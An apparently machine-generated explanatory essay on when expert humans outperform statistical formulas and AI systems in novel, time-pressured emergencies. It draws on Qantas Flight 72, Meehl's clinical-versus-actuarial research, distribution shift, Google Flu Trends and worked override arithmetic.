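# When expert humans outperform statistical and AI systems in novel emergencies

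## The claim and what would count as a test of it

Researchers have argued since the 1950s about whether experienced people or fixed formulas make better decisions, and the argument now includes AI systems. The case for the expert sounds strongest in emergencies. A formula or a trained model depends on past cases, so an experienced person ought to decide better when a danger is new and there is little time to think. A flight off Western Australia in 2008 shows what a disagreement between an expert and an automated system can look like.

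On 7 October 2008 Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet in clear weather when the autopilot disconnected. The captain took manual control. Stall warnings sounded, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the captain's display fluctuated. Two minutes later the nose dropped. According to the interim report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), *In-flight upset* (2009), the captain pulled back on the sidestick, at first with no apparent effect. The aircraft then responded, having lost 650 feet. A second, milder dive followed within three minutes. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured.

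The aircraft's flight control computers had commanded the dives. The ATSB's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traced the commands to one of three sensor units, which was sending bursts of false values for the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. Too large an angle stalls the wing, and lowering the nose is the remedy. The computers compared three independent readings, and when one strayed from the others they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This rule failed to filter out false spikes that came 1.2 seconds apart. The ATSB still called the rule very effective. It knew of no other case, in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, in which the flaw had pitched an aircraft down.

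On Flight 72, a person and an automated system made opposite decisions about the same aircraft at the same moment, and the person was right. The general claim is that experts tend to decide better than formulas and AI systems in a new kind of emergency when there is little time. Flight 72 fits this claim but is a weak test of it. People remember the flight because the automation failed, and accident records don't include the flights on which the same rule filtered out a bad reading. The false command also lasted less than two seconds, so the aircraft may have recovered as much because the command ended as because the captain pulled back.

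Two research traditions have shaped the dispute. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a monograph on about twenty studies that compared clinical judgment with actuarial, or mechanical, prediction. Clinical judgment, in any field, means combining the information about a case in one's head. Mechanical prediction combines it by a fixed rule, so the same inputs always give the same output. The rule nearly always did better. In the 1980s Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied commanders of firefighting companies and found that they usually arrived at a workable action without comparing options. That work grew into naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide in real settings under pressure and uncertainty. Daniel Kahneman, a sceptic about expert intuition who had read Meehl as a young army psychologist, later worked with Klein to map their differences.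 In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein reported that they agreed most of the time. Their traditions measure professionals against different standards, however. Meehl's successors use the best statistical prediction from the available information, while Klein's use the best practitioners in the field, so a clinician can outperform every novice and still be less accurate than a formula.

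### Experts, emergencies and deadlines

*Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) defines an expert as someone whose knowledge of a particular domain, gained through experience or training, leads to superior and reproducible performance. Reputation is not enough under this definition, which excludes an astrologer who reasons consistently, even eloquently, about the stars but whose predictions bear no relation to events. Field researchers often cannot apply such a strict standard because fire captains, for example, have no equivalent of a chess rating. Kahneman and Klein note that naturalistic studies mostly rely on the judgment of peers.

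Defining experts by their record of superior performance complicates the claim, because that record comes from past cases and a new kind of emergency lies outside them. Larrick and Feiler stress that such performance transfers poorly from one domain to another. The ability to escape checkmate, for example, does not help anyone detect fraud. A study therefore has to test whether a captain is still an expert when the aircraft does something no captain has trained for, rather than assume it by calling the participants experts.

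A novel emergency is a dangerous situation that needs action soon and whose main features neither the expert's training nor the system's data covered. The definition is limited to main features because every fire differs from others in some way. More importantly, the emergency must be new to both the expert and the system. On Flight 72, the pattern of sensor spikes was new to the software, and the manufacturer wrote crew procedures for that sensor failure only afterwards, but pulling back when the nose drops is ordinary flying. A human success in a case like that may show only that the person's experience was wider than the program's.

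Time pressure means having so little time to decide that it changes how someone decides. Fire commanders work under it because, as Kahneman and Klein describe, they have no time to list options and evaluate each one. The limit may be seconds in a cockpit or hours on a flooding river. It need not constrain people and machines equally, since two seconds is a long time for a flight computer. A deadline can also rule out a slow simulation but not a fast one.

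### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system or person learned from and the cases they now face. Here *x* is what an observer can see of a case, *y* is what the observer wants to know, *p* denotes probabilities in past cases, and *q* denotes probabilities in the new situation. It matters a good deal which probabilities have changed.

**Familiar causes can occur in unusual proportions.** Each cause still produces the same signs, so *q*(*x*|*y*) = *p*(*x*|*y*), but some causes have become more common, so *q*(*y*) ≠ *p*(*y*). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines this as prior probability shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, when the same symptoms indicate a higher probability of the disease. Suppose 80% of people with an illness have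 a certain symptom, and 10% of people without it do too. If one patient in a hundred has the illness, a patient with the symptom has a 7% chance of having it; if one in five has it, the chance is 67%. Anyone who notices the change can correct for it by updating one number, the proportion of patients who have the illness.

**Known causes beyond the recorded range.** Here the relation between *x* and *y* may well still hold, but the new values of *x* lie where no past case did, so nobody has observed the relation there. Record-breaking heat is the standard example, and weather researchers have a way of measuring how far out such a case lies. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, define the depth of a heat record as

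*d* = (*x* − *r*) / *s*,

where *x* is the new temperature, *r* the old record for that place and calendar month, and *s* the standard deviation of that month's maxima over the historical years. With an old record of 40 °C and a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, a reading of 43 °C has a depth of 2. Most fields have no such ruler, and how novel a case was depends on how a researcher chooses to describe it.

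**When the mechanism changes**, the same signs lead to a different outcome, so *q*(*y*|*x*) ≠ *p*(*y*|*x*). This is called concept shift. For example, Li and colleagues explain in *Augmentation of WRF-Hydro to simulate postfire debris flow susceptibility* that after a wildfire, fewer leaves catch the rain, and the soil absorbs less water and repels more of it. Rain that a forested slope would have absorbed can then cause a flash flood. In July 2025, a storm broke over the burned hills above Ruidoso, a village in New Mexico. The first emergency alert, at 2:15 p.m., named the burn scar, according to an Associated Press review carried by Newsday. A forecaster who knows about a fire can allow for it, but a model may have no input for that information. Abolafia-Rosenzweig points out in *Evaluating land surface model skill* that neither the Noah-MP land surface model nor the WRF-Hydro modelling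 system explicitly represents the effects of fire.

A real emergency can be novel in more than one way. The river at Ruidoso rose more than 20 feet, nearly five feet above the record set a year earlier, as Insurance Journal reported in *New Mexico Village Rebuilds All Over Again After Record-Breaking Flash Flood* (2025). From the water level alone, this looks like a known cause beyond its recorded range. But the burned slopes had also changed the mechanism, and officials called the rainfall itself historic. A model that failed on this flood could have failed because of the extreme conditions or the changed mechanism, and the remedies differ.

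### Novelty and speed

Novelty and time pressure often arrive together, but they are separate properties, and crossing them gives four situations.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A loan officer assessing an application | A fire commander at an ordinary house fire |
| **Novel** | Health officials in the first weeks of an unknown virus | The crew of Flight 72 |

Most direct comparisons between people and formulas belong in the familiar and slow cell, because tasks for which a formula exists have usually come up many times before. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for building a formula include a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome and a low risk that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. Research on fast decisions comes largely from fire grounds, hospital wards and ships, often with no formula for comparison. The claim concerns the novel and fast cell,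 which is the hardest to study because such cases are rare and nobody can rerun them.

Evidence from one cell may mislead about another. A deadline could hurt a person's performance more than a computer's, while a changed mechanism could do the reverse. An experiment that introduces both at once cannot separate their effects.

### Four tasks and five kinds of system

"Deciding better" covers at least four tasks, and Flight 72 involved all of them. The crew had to notice that something was wrong with the readings. They had to predict whether the aircraft would dive again, and they diverted partly because they judged that it might. They had to choose among listed actions. The warning display called for switching one flight control computer off and on again, and the second dive came shortly after they did so. Finally, they had no listed actions for the sensor fault itself, so they would have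 had to invent any remedy. Once the manufacturer issued its procedures, the next crew to face the same fault would be choosing among listed actions.

The tasks also differ in how easy they are to score. Predictions can eventually be checked against outcomes, and errors in choosing among listed actions can be counted. Noticing an anomaly is harder to score, because a person who suspects trouble everywhere will catch every real fault. Kahneman and Klein consider the ability to recognise anomalous cases a mark of authentic expertise, and they cite physicians who realise that a patient fits no familiar category. Invention has no set of correct answers to score against, and a formula that outputs a risk score cannot attempt it.

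The machines differ from each other at least as much as the tasks do:

- A *fixed formula*, such as a hospital risk score, combines a short list of variables with set weights and ignores everything else.
- A *machine-learning model trained for one task* derives its own rule from a large set of past cases. Learned weather models are of this kind.
- A *physics-based model* computes outcomes from equations. Van Velthoven and colleagues observe that the equations of atmospheric motion have no special boundary at a historical record. They help less when the thing that changed, like burned soil, is missing from the model.
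- *Rule-based automation*, such as the flight computers on the A330, carries out instructions that engineers wrote in advance for conditions they foresaw.
- A *general language model* learns from an enormous body of text and can respond to almost any description of a situation, including one with no precedent. Its training text may well include accident reports, which makes it hard to establish that a past emergency is novel to it.

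A failure of the flight computers is therefore no evidence about language models, and the success of a physics-based forecast is little evidence about a hospital score. Results can also fail to carry over between systems of the same kind. Van Velthoven and colleagues warn against applying conclusions about learned weather models that issue a single value to those that issue a range of possible outcomes.

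### What a fair test needs

Humans and machines have to face the same cases. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) found that much machine learning research lacked this and other basics. One study declared a classifier better than humans at labelling images after comparing it with a single annotator. They ask researchers to match the trials, report the number and skill of the participants, and allow for irrelevant differences such as human fatigue. Machines need a similar allowance. *Performance* on a task may not reflect underlying *competence*, because the way a tester sets the task can hide an ability in people or machines. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* takes this distinction from the psychologist Chaz Firestone.

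The expert and the system also need the same information, or the test should state how their information differs. In the studies Meehl reviewed, the formulas used only part of what the clinicians had. In court, the judge may see things that never enter the recorded data, a complication that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats formally. In an emergency, this difference may fully explain why the expert does better. A pilot can look at the horizon, while the computers on Flight 72 had only their sensors. A better sensor might close the gap if experts win because they can see more, but it won't if they win because they reason better from the same facts.

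A test requires a known outcome, which can be hard to establish. Doctors order the decisive test mainly for patients they already suspect, so the records hold true diagnoses for a skewed selection of people. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines this problem for models that look for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, in electrocardiograms. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such records estimates how likely the condition is in someone a human already thought likely to have it, rather than in any given person. In emergencies, the action also changes the outcome. Nobody can know whether Flight 72 would have dived a third time had it continued to Perth. Weather forecasts avoid this second problem because they don't change the weather, but researchers must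 still choose which reconstruction of the weather to treat as the truth, and Van Velthoven and colleagues show that this choice alone can reverse a ranking.

Finally, a test must count successes, misses and false alarms. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is misleading to judge forecasts only on the extremes that happened. Let *Y* be the temperature and *t* the threshold for an extreme. If the score is the squared error over all days, the best forecast is the expected value, E[*Y*]. If the score covers only the days when the temperature exceeded the threshold, the best forecast is E[*Y* | *Y* > *t*], the expected temperature given that an extreme occurs, so a forecaster does best by predicting an extreme every day. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. A collection of stories about experts who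 sensed danger in time has the same defect, because it leaves out the hunches that were wrong.

Researchers who count both false alarms and misses still have to choose how to weigh them against each other. One score that Biegert and colleagues examine penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. In an emergency, choosing the weights means comparing harms, for example the harm of evacuating a town unnecessarily and the harm of leaving its people in the path of a flood. Two studies that weigh the errors differently can rank the same expert and the same system in opposite orders.

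## Theoretical reasons for expecting a human advantage, and reasons against

Novel emergencies rarely allow such a fair test, so much of the dispute rests on theories about what experts and machines each need to decide well, and whether a novel emergency provides it. Meehl, who spent decades defending formulas, also made the best-known argument for the expert.

### Broken-leg cues

Meehl imagined a sociologist whose equation predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night. In Grove and Meehl's (1996) version, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going on Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody would still accept the 84% estimate. A broken-leg cue is a rare, decisive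 fact like this one that the formula does not take into account.

Researchers leave such facts out of their formulas because each one is rare. But Grove and Meehl point out that there may be many different ones, and that together they may affect a sizable share of cases. Emergencies seem to be full of them.

Grove and Meehl still warn against applying the example too broadly. It depends on two near-certain facts, that the person is wearing a cast and that a cast makes walking difficult. A parole board that departs from its formula because of some special circumstance usually has no comparable certainty about either the circumstance or its effect. They support the warning with arithmetic. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make yes-or-no predictions about 1,000 people and agree on 800. They are equally accurate on those 800, and exactly one of them is right in each of the other 200 cases.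 If the clinician were right in most of those 200, the clinician would be more accurate overall. Since comparative studies show that clinicians are rarely more accurate than formulas, Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' overrides tend to be wrong.

Grove and Meehl concede a gap in the argument. Many disagreements between clinician and formula arise because the clinician has weighed the same facts badly or inconsistently, not because of a deliberate override, and these errors could outweigh a smaller number of good broken-leg decisions. They suggest that clinicians should override only when the evidence passes a high threshold. In 1996 they knew of no study that had examined the question. Later attempts to measure the effects of overrides belong with the comparative studies.

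The comparisons also came mostly from routine, unhurried work. If one case in a hundred was truly new, clinicians could have been right about nearly all of those cases and barely changed the average. The arithmetic is therefore a good reason to distrust overrides in ordinary work, but a much weaker reason to distrust them in emergencies.

The broken-leg example is also limited, because people are familiar with broken legs even though the equation doesn't account for them. Pulling back on the sidestick on Flight 72 was similarly familiar to pilots. When an emergency is new to everyone, people may recognize that something is odd but have no idea what it will do.

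### Information the system never receives

A person at the scene may notice things that no sensor or form records. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who detected infections partly from signs that had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, so a formula built from that literature could not have used those signs.

More information does not guarantee a better prediction, however. Grove and Meehl recount a 1943 study by the psychologist Theodore Sarbin, in which college counsellors predicted the grades of new students. The counsellors had test scores, personality and interest inventories, an eight-page personal record and an interview. An equation using only an aptitude score and the high school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men. The counsellors' extra information apparently did little to help them predict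 grades.

An information gap is also a reason to have a person at the scene, but not necessarily to have that person decide. Grove and Meehl note that a nurse's description of a patient as "withdrawn" can go into a formula like any other fact. This works for familiar observations, but a fact that has never come up before has no weight in any formula, and in a fast emergency nobody has time to estimate one. A general language model can at least take in the new fact in ordinary words, if someone has time to describe it.

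### Causal knowledge after the mechanism changes

When a mechanism changes, what a model learned from past cases goes out of date. Someone who understands the mechanism can replace the part that changed and keep the rest. The burned hills above Ruidoso are a convenient example. In simplified form,

runoff = rain − water caught by leaves − water absorbed by soil.

Suppose that before the fire, a 40 mm storm left 5 mm on the leaves and 30 mm in the soil, so 5 mm ran off. A model trained on such storms would predict about 5 mm of runoff from the next one. If the fire has cut the amounts held by the leaves and soil to 1 mm and 10 mm, then 29 mm will run off, nearly six times as much. The equation still holds, and a hydrologist who knows about the fire has to revise only two of its terms.

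The broken-leg example works in much the same way. As Grove and Meehl observe, a hip cast's effect on movement is not specific to cinema-going, so people can apply what they know about it to questions that nobody has studied.

The hydrologist can work out the direction of the change with little effort, but the figure of 29 mm depends on how much water burned soil still absorbs, which has to be measured. Knowing that the flood will be worse may be enough to justify an evacuation but not to decide which streets to evacuate. A physics-based model with a term for soil absorption would also give the right answer once someone changed the value, so the human contribution there is knowing that the value needs changing.

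People's causal beliefs can also be wrong, and experience doesn't always correct them. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues, without washing hands between patients, and so gave them the disease, which made the predictions seem correct.

### New goals and invented actions

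People can drop the goal a system was built to serve. The Flight 72 crew chose to divert, a decision that was not part of the flight control computers' task.

Clinicians have made a similar claim, saying that they wanted to change what patients do and not merely predict it. Grove and Meehl reply that choosing an action already involves a prediction, because nobody intervenes without some expectation that it will help. Inventing an action therefore requires predicting the effect of something nobody has tried. Fire commanders often check an action by imagining it carried out, a step in what field researchers call a recognition-primed decision, but this check is only as accurate as the commander's understanding of fires.

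Kahneman and Klein regard creative intuition as an unusual ability to find patterns in memory. They cite a test in which people look for one word connected with *dive*, *light* and *rocket*. Few people find *sky*, but everyone accepts it once they hear it. If ideas are easier to check than to come up with, they don't have to come from the expert. A general language model can also propose actions, and experts might be more useful judging those proposals than proposing actions themselves. But actions in an emergency may be harder to check than answers to a word puzzle, because a bad idea can look as plausible as a good one until somebody tries it.

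### Experts also learn from past cases

Much expert judgment is recognition rather than the reasoning these arguments assume. Kahneman and Klein adopt a definition from the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon, in which a cue calls up something stored in memory and intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A chess master may have stored 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, but Kahneman and Klein note that chess is one of the few activities in which a master never meets a genuinely new challenge.

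On this account, skilled intuition requires two things. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning identifiable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Kahneman and Klein think that medicine and firefighting offer fairly valid cues, while long-range political forecasting offers practically none. Their example of a missing opportunity to learn is itself a novel emergency: firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost some of their heat shielding. There may well be signs that such a building is about to fall, but no firefighter has had the practice to learn them.

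A changed mechanism can also undermine the other condition. The cue is still there but now means something else, which may be worse than having no cue. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, distinguish the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they apply it. They call a learning environment kind when the two match closely and wicked when they do not, and they consider a close match necessary for accurate inference. The mismatch is known in machine learning as distribution shift, and a novel emergency is by definition wicked for both the expert and the trained model.

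Experts may not be able to tell when their intuition is unreliable. Kahneman and Klein find no subjective marker that separates a skilled intuition from a poor one, because confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is and much less on how good it is. They do credit experts with spotting anomalies in a situation, but experts seem to have no special skill at judging whether their own hunches deserve trust. A fire captain could therefore be right that a fire is unlike the others and then confidently wrong about what to do next.

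The theoretical case for experts looks better for novel emergencies that unfold over hours than for those that unfold in seconds. Recognition is fast, but it depends on past cases and so is least reliable in new situations. Reasoning about a changed mechanism, inventing an action and questioning a first impression depend less on past cases, but they take longer. An expert with an hour to spare can use these slower abilities, while one with ten seconds has to rely mostly on recognition. Kahneman and Klein note that self-monitoring also suffers when another demanding task occupies the mind.

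### Familiar parts of an unfamiliar whole

An emergency can be new as a whole but consist of things an expert has handled before, and some of that experience ought to transfer. The captain in the damaged skyscraper has never seen that building fail, but has read smoke, placed crews and judged when to call for more.

Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise gives partial support for expecting a human advantage. They hold that professionals are usually skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors may be good at assessing accounts receivable and much less good at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. If these skills are separate, an expert whose skill at one task fails in a novel emergency may still be good at others. But neither professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell where their skill ends. A fire captain who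 reads smoke correctly may sound just as confident about whether a steel structure will hold, even if he lacks the skill to judge it.

If the danger in a fire is *f*(*a*) + *g*(*b*), where *a* describes the building and *b* the fuel, someone who has learned *f* and *g* separately can judge a combination of building and fuel that has never occurred. If the two interact, so that a certain fuel is harmless in most buildings and lethal in one, adding the two gives the wrong answer. In Grove and Meehl's review, formulas that allowed one variable to strengthen the effect of another were only about two percentage points more accurate than those that did not, excluding one very large study. Interactions apparently mattered little in those tasks. It would be rash to assume the same of a building that has lost its fireproofing, since in many disasters the danger comes from the combination of factors.

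Statistical formulas, like people, can handle new combinations of familiar facts. Grove and Meehl mention that ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 possible combinations, so even a large set of cases will include few or no examples of many of them. A formula that adds up points for each fact can easily score the missing combinations, though it fails, as a person would, when the facts interact in a way it leaves out. But a person who knows how the facts are causally related can suspect such an interaction, so any human advantage here again depends on causal knowledge.

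### Simple rules in unstable conditions

When conditions change, a very simple rule can do better than either an expert or a complex model, though debates about experts and machines tend to assume that the machine is complex. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) tested a very simple rule against Google Flu Trends, a service that used web searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were related to flu.

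Google's engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted them to flu data from 2003 to 2007. In a test on data from 2007 to 2008, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. In 2009 the model missed swine flu, which spread in summer, when the training data had always shown little flu. Google raised the number of variables to about 160, but the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. After two more updates, Google closed the service in 2015.

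The rule that Katsikopoulos and colleagues set against it, the recency heuristic, predicts that this week's figure will equal last week's:

*p*ₜ = *o*ₜ₋₁,

where *p* is the prediction, *o* the official figure and *t* the week. From March 2007 to August 2015 the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. These numbers flatter the rule a little. Health officials revise their weekly figures, and the comparison used the final ones, which nobody had at the time. With the first-release figures, where these exist, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42, and a regression on the previous week's figure did slightly better than the rule, at 0.24.

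How could one number beat 50 million queries? Part of the explanation is a standard result in statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the difference between a method's average prediction and the true average. Variance is how much its predictions would vary if it had learned from different samples of the same data. Adding adjustable parameters usually lowers bias and raises variance. The recency rule has no parameters to estimate, so Katsikopoulos and colleagues put its variance at zero, and it can predict more accurately than a rival method as long as its bias is not much larger. Expert judgment also has variance. According to Kahneman and Klein, people often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice, and formulas owe much of their advantage over people to consistency.

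However, bias and variance describe samples from a fixed population, and swine flu changed the population. The economist Jennifer Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argues that the recency rule succeeded because it was adaptable, not because it was simple. To reproduce her reasoning, suppose a weekly figure scatters around a fixed average with variance σ², and the average then jumps by δ. The table gives the expected squared error of two equally simple rules.

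| | Before the jump | In the week of the jump | Every week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the old average | σ² | δ² + σ² | δ² + σ² |
| Predict last week's figure | 2σ² | δ² + 2σ² | 2σ² |

The recency rule does worse while nothing changes, because last week's random scatter adds to this week's. After the jump, it does better whenever δ is larger than σ. The other rule never recovers, although it is equally simple. Castle adds that complex models can also adapt, and that a highly complex one won the recent M4 forecasting competition.

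She also points out that the recency rule fails when an epidemic grows exponentially. If infections double each week from 100 to 200 to 400, the rule always predicts half the true number. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) responded to their critics with a second rule, the trend-recency heuristic. Following a trend reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Adding last week's rise to last week's figure gives 300, when the true number is 400.

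Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite William Sherden's 1998 conclusion that economists forecast steady quantities, such as government spending, better than simple rules did, but forecast volatile ones, such as interest rates, worse. Economic forecasting is not an emergency, but this pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if experts adapted better to change. It suggests that a test of experts under changing conditions should also compare them with a simple rule, since outperforming a complex model that failed to adapt is weak evidence of an expert advantage.

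However, such rules have a narrow use. They need a series of regular measurements, and the crew of Flight 72 had no series of dives to extrapolate from. Castle notes that the rules also cannot compare policies. For example, last week's flu figure cannot be used to predict what closing the schools would do.

### When overriding pays

Even if experts do better than the machine in novel cases, other conditions must hold before they should be free to override it. A hypothetical example shows what those conditions are.

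A model is right in 90% of routine cases and 55% of novel ones. An expert is right in 80% and 70%. Novel cases make up 1% of the total. The expert takes over in 80% of the novel cases and, by false alarm, in a share *f* of the routine ones. Each takeover in a novel case raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.15, and each false alarm lowers it by 0.10. If all errors are equally serious, overriding helps only when

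0.01 × 0.8 × 0.15 > 0.99 × *f* × 0.10,

which means that *f* must stay below about 1.2%. The same thing in numbers of correct decisions, for 10,000 cases:

| Who decides | Novel cases right (of 100) | Routine cases right (of 9,900) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, always | 55 | 8,910 | 8,965 |
| Expert, always | 70 | 7,920 | 7,990 |
| Expert in 80 novel cases, no false alarms | 67 | 8,910 | 8,977 |
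| The same, with 120 false alarms | 67 | 8,898 | 8,965 |
| The same, with 500 false alarms | 67 | 8,860 | 8,927 |

At this detection rate, an expert who is clearly better in novel cases gains at most 12 correct decisions in 10,000, and 120 false alarms cancel that gain. The expert improves overall results only if they are more than 66 times as likely to take over in a novel case as in a routine one. That is hard to achieve when relying on a sense that something is off.

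The limit on *f* depends heavily on the stakes and nearly as much on the share of novel cases. If an error in a novel case does ten times as much harm as an error in a routine one, the limit rises to about 12%, and only one takeover in sixteen needs to be justified. In a crisis where one case in ten is new, the limit is about 13% even with equal stakes. A rule for overrides that makes sense during a disaster could therefore do harm on an ordinary day, so someone has to judge which conditions apply.

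The example assumes that the expert is as accurate as usual in the cases that set off false alarms, though these may be harder than most. It also leaves out the time a takeover uses. The person need not be the one who sorts the cases, either. Under deferral, an AI system passes the cases it handles poorly to a person, though it then has to recognise them.

Meehl and Rosen (1955) made a related point about psychological tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. When a condition is rare, a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. An expert's feeling that a case is new is a test for a rare condition. Being better in novel cases therefore does not by itself justify discretion, because the expert must also recognise those cases and seldom mistake ordinary ones for them. The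 skill at spotting anomalies that Kahneman and Klein admire in experts is relevant to the 80% in the example, but it does not provide a value for *f*.

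## Studies that compare experts with formulas on the same cases

Researchers need cases that both experts and a formula have judged, with known outcomes, to learn how often experts are right to override the formula. Psychologists and sociologists have collected such cases since the 1920s. Nearly all come from routine institutional decisions, such as who gets parole, a job or a college place.

### Meehl's design

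In 1954 Meehl distinguished the kind of information a prediction uses from the way someone combines it. A psychologist can put test scores into an equation or read them and form an impression, and can do either with an interviewer's notes. Meehl's comparison concerns only how the information is combined. The clinician and the formula predict the same outcome for the same people, and the researcher later counts each one's correct predictions. The clinician can be given extra information, since that can only favour the clinician.

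A 1941 study by Wittman, which Grove and Meehl describe, followed this pattern. Wittman drew up a 30-item scale to predict which patients with schizophrenia would improve after electroshock therapy, using their social histories and psychiatric examinations. Some items were fairly objective, such as how long the psychosis had lasted. Others were highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. Wittman set each item's weight by judgment, guided by how often the item appeared in earlier studies and how important researchers had considered it. The psychiatric staff met before treatment and gave their own prognosis. After treatment, a staff meeting rated each patient's result on a five-step scale.

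| Result of treatment | Psychiatrists correct | Scale correct | Number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |
| Much improved | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Improved | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Slightly improved | 34% | 46% | 31 |
| Unimproved | 49% | 85% | 139 |

Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. Grove and Meehl suspect that the earlier prognoses influenced the final ratings, so the psychiatrists' true accuracy was probably even lower. Yet the scale consisted largely of the sort of impressions psychiatrists form every day. The staff could apparently observe useful things about their patients but lost much of the benefit when they combined those observations.

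The earliest comparison of experts with a formula that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928. The sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 Illinois parolees and counted the favourable ones. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

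### The pooled results

Grove and Meehl summarised a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier research) of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They called a study a tie unless one side's advantage was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By this standard, formulas did better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and 64 were ties. In the full report, which Grove and four colleagues published in 2000, formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, depending on the analysis.

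Formulas seldom do worse than clinicians, but often do only about as well. When the two perform equally, Grove and Meehl would choose the formula because it usually costs less. That makes sense for a clinic that pays for long case conferences, but it is less persuasive in an emergency, where an experienced captain or doctor is usually there anyway.

A second meta-analysis, from 2006, covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners from 56 years of research. In its most stringent sample, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. The gap varied with the type of prediction, the setting and the amount of information available.

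The gap is larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples of job applicants, employees and students. The formulas' predictions of job performance had an average correlation of 0.44 with the outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The experts' predictions averaged 0.28, although the experts knew the jobs and organisations and sometimes had more information. The formulas also did better on training results (0.31 against 0.16) and student grades (0.58 against 0.48). The difference was smaller for promotion (0.42 against 0.36), and there was practically none for academic results other than grades. A formula tends to fit the quirks of the sample it came from. When Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this as strictly as they could, the formulas' lead disappeared for two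 of the five outcomes, but the experts did not do better than the formulas on either.

Clinicians did better than the formulas in eight studies. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find a field where clinicians excel, but these studies involved no particular type of prediction or profession and had no other obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attributed the results to chance combined with the extra information that most studies gave the clinicians. The clinicians' experience also made little or no difference.

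That explanation fits the only one of the 25 samples listed by Kuncel and colleagues in which judgment did better, with a correlation of 0.74 for faculty ratings and 0.54 for the formula. The sample included just 38 students, and the faculty had a measure of past achievement that the formula did not use. Medicine may be a more serious exception. A review of rules for diagnosing disease found that they were rarely better than doctors' own judgment. Rules and doctors differed mostly in their threshold for calling a patient ill, so which did better depended on how harmful a missed case was compared with a false alarm.

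### Why formulas do well

People don't apply their own rules consistently. In 1970 Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had rated patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality-test profiles. He fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. Each equation predicted those diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated. Grove and Meehl note that the effect is small, but that 15 studies on various tasks have reproduced it.

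The lens model, a framework that Kuncel and colleagues recommend for research on hiring, helps separate the reasons. Its standard equation is

*r* = *G R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²),

where *r* is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes. *R*ₑ is the highest correlation that a weighted sum of the recorded facts can reach. *R*ₛ measures how consistently the expert follows their own weights, and *G* how closely predictions from those weights match predictions from the best ones. *C* measures insight: whether the expert's departures from their usual rule correspond to something the formula misses.

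Suppose the best formula has an accuracy of 0.6, and an expert has good weights (*G* = 0.9), decent consistency (*R*ₛ = 0.8) and no special insight (*C* = 0). The expert's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.43. An equation that copied the expert's weights would reach 0.54. To match the best formula, the expert would need a *C* of 0.35, but Kuncel and colleagues report that researchers typically find values at or near zero.

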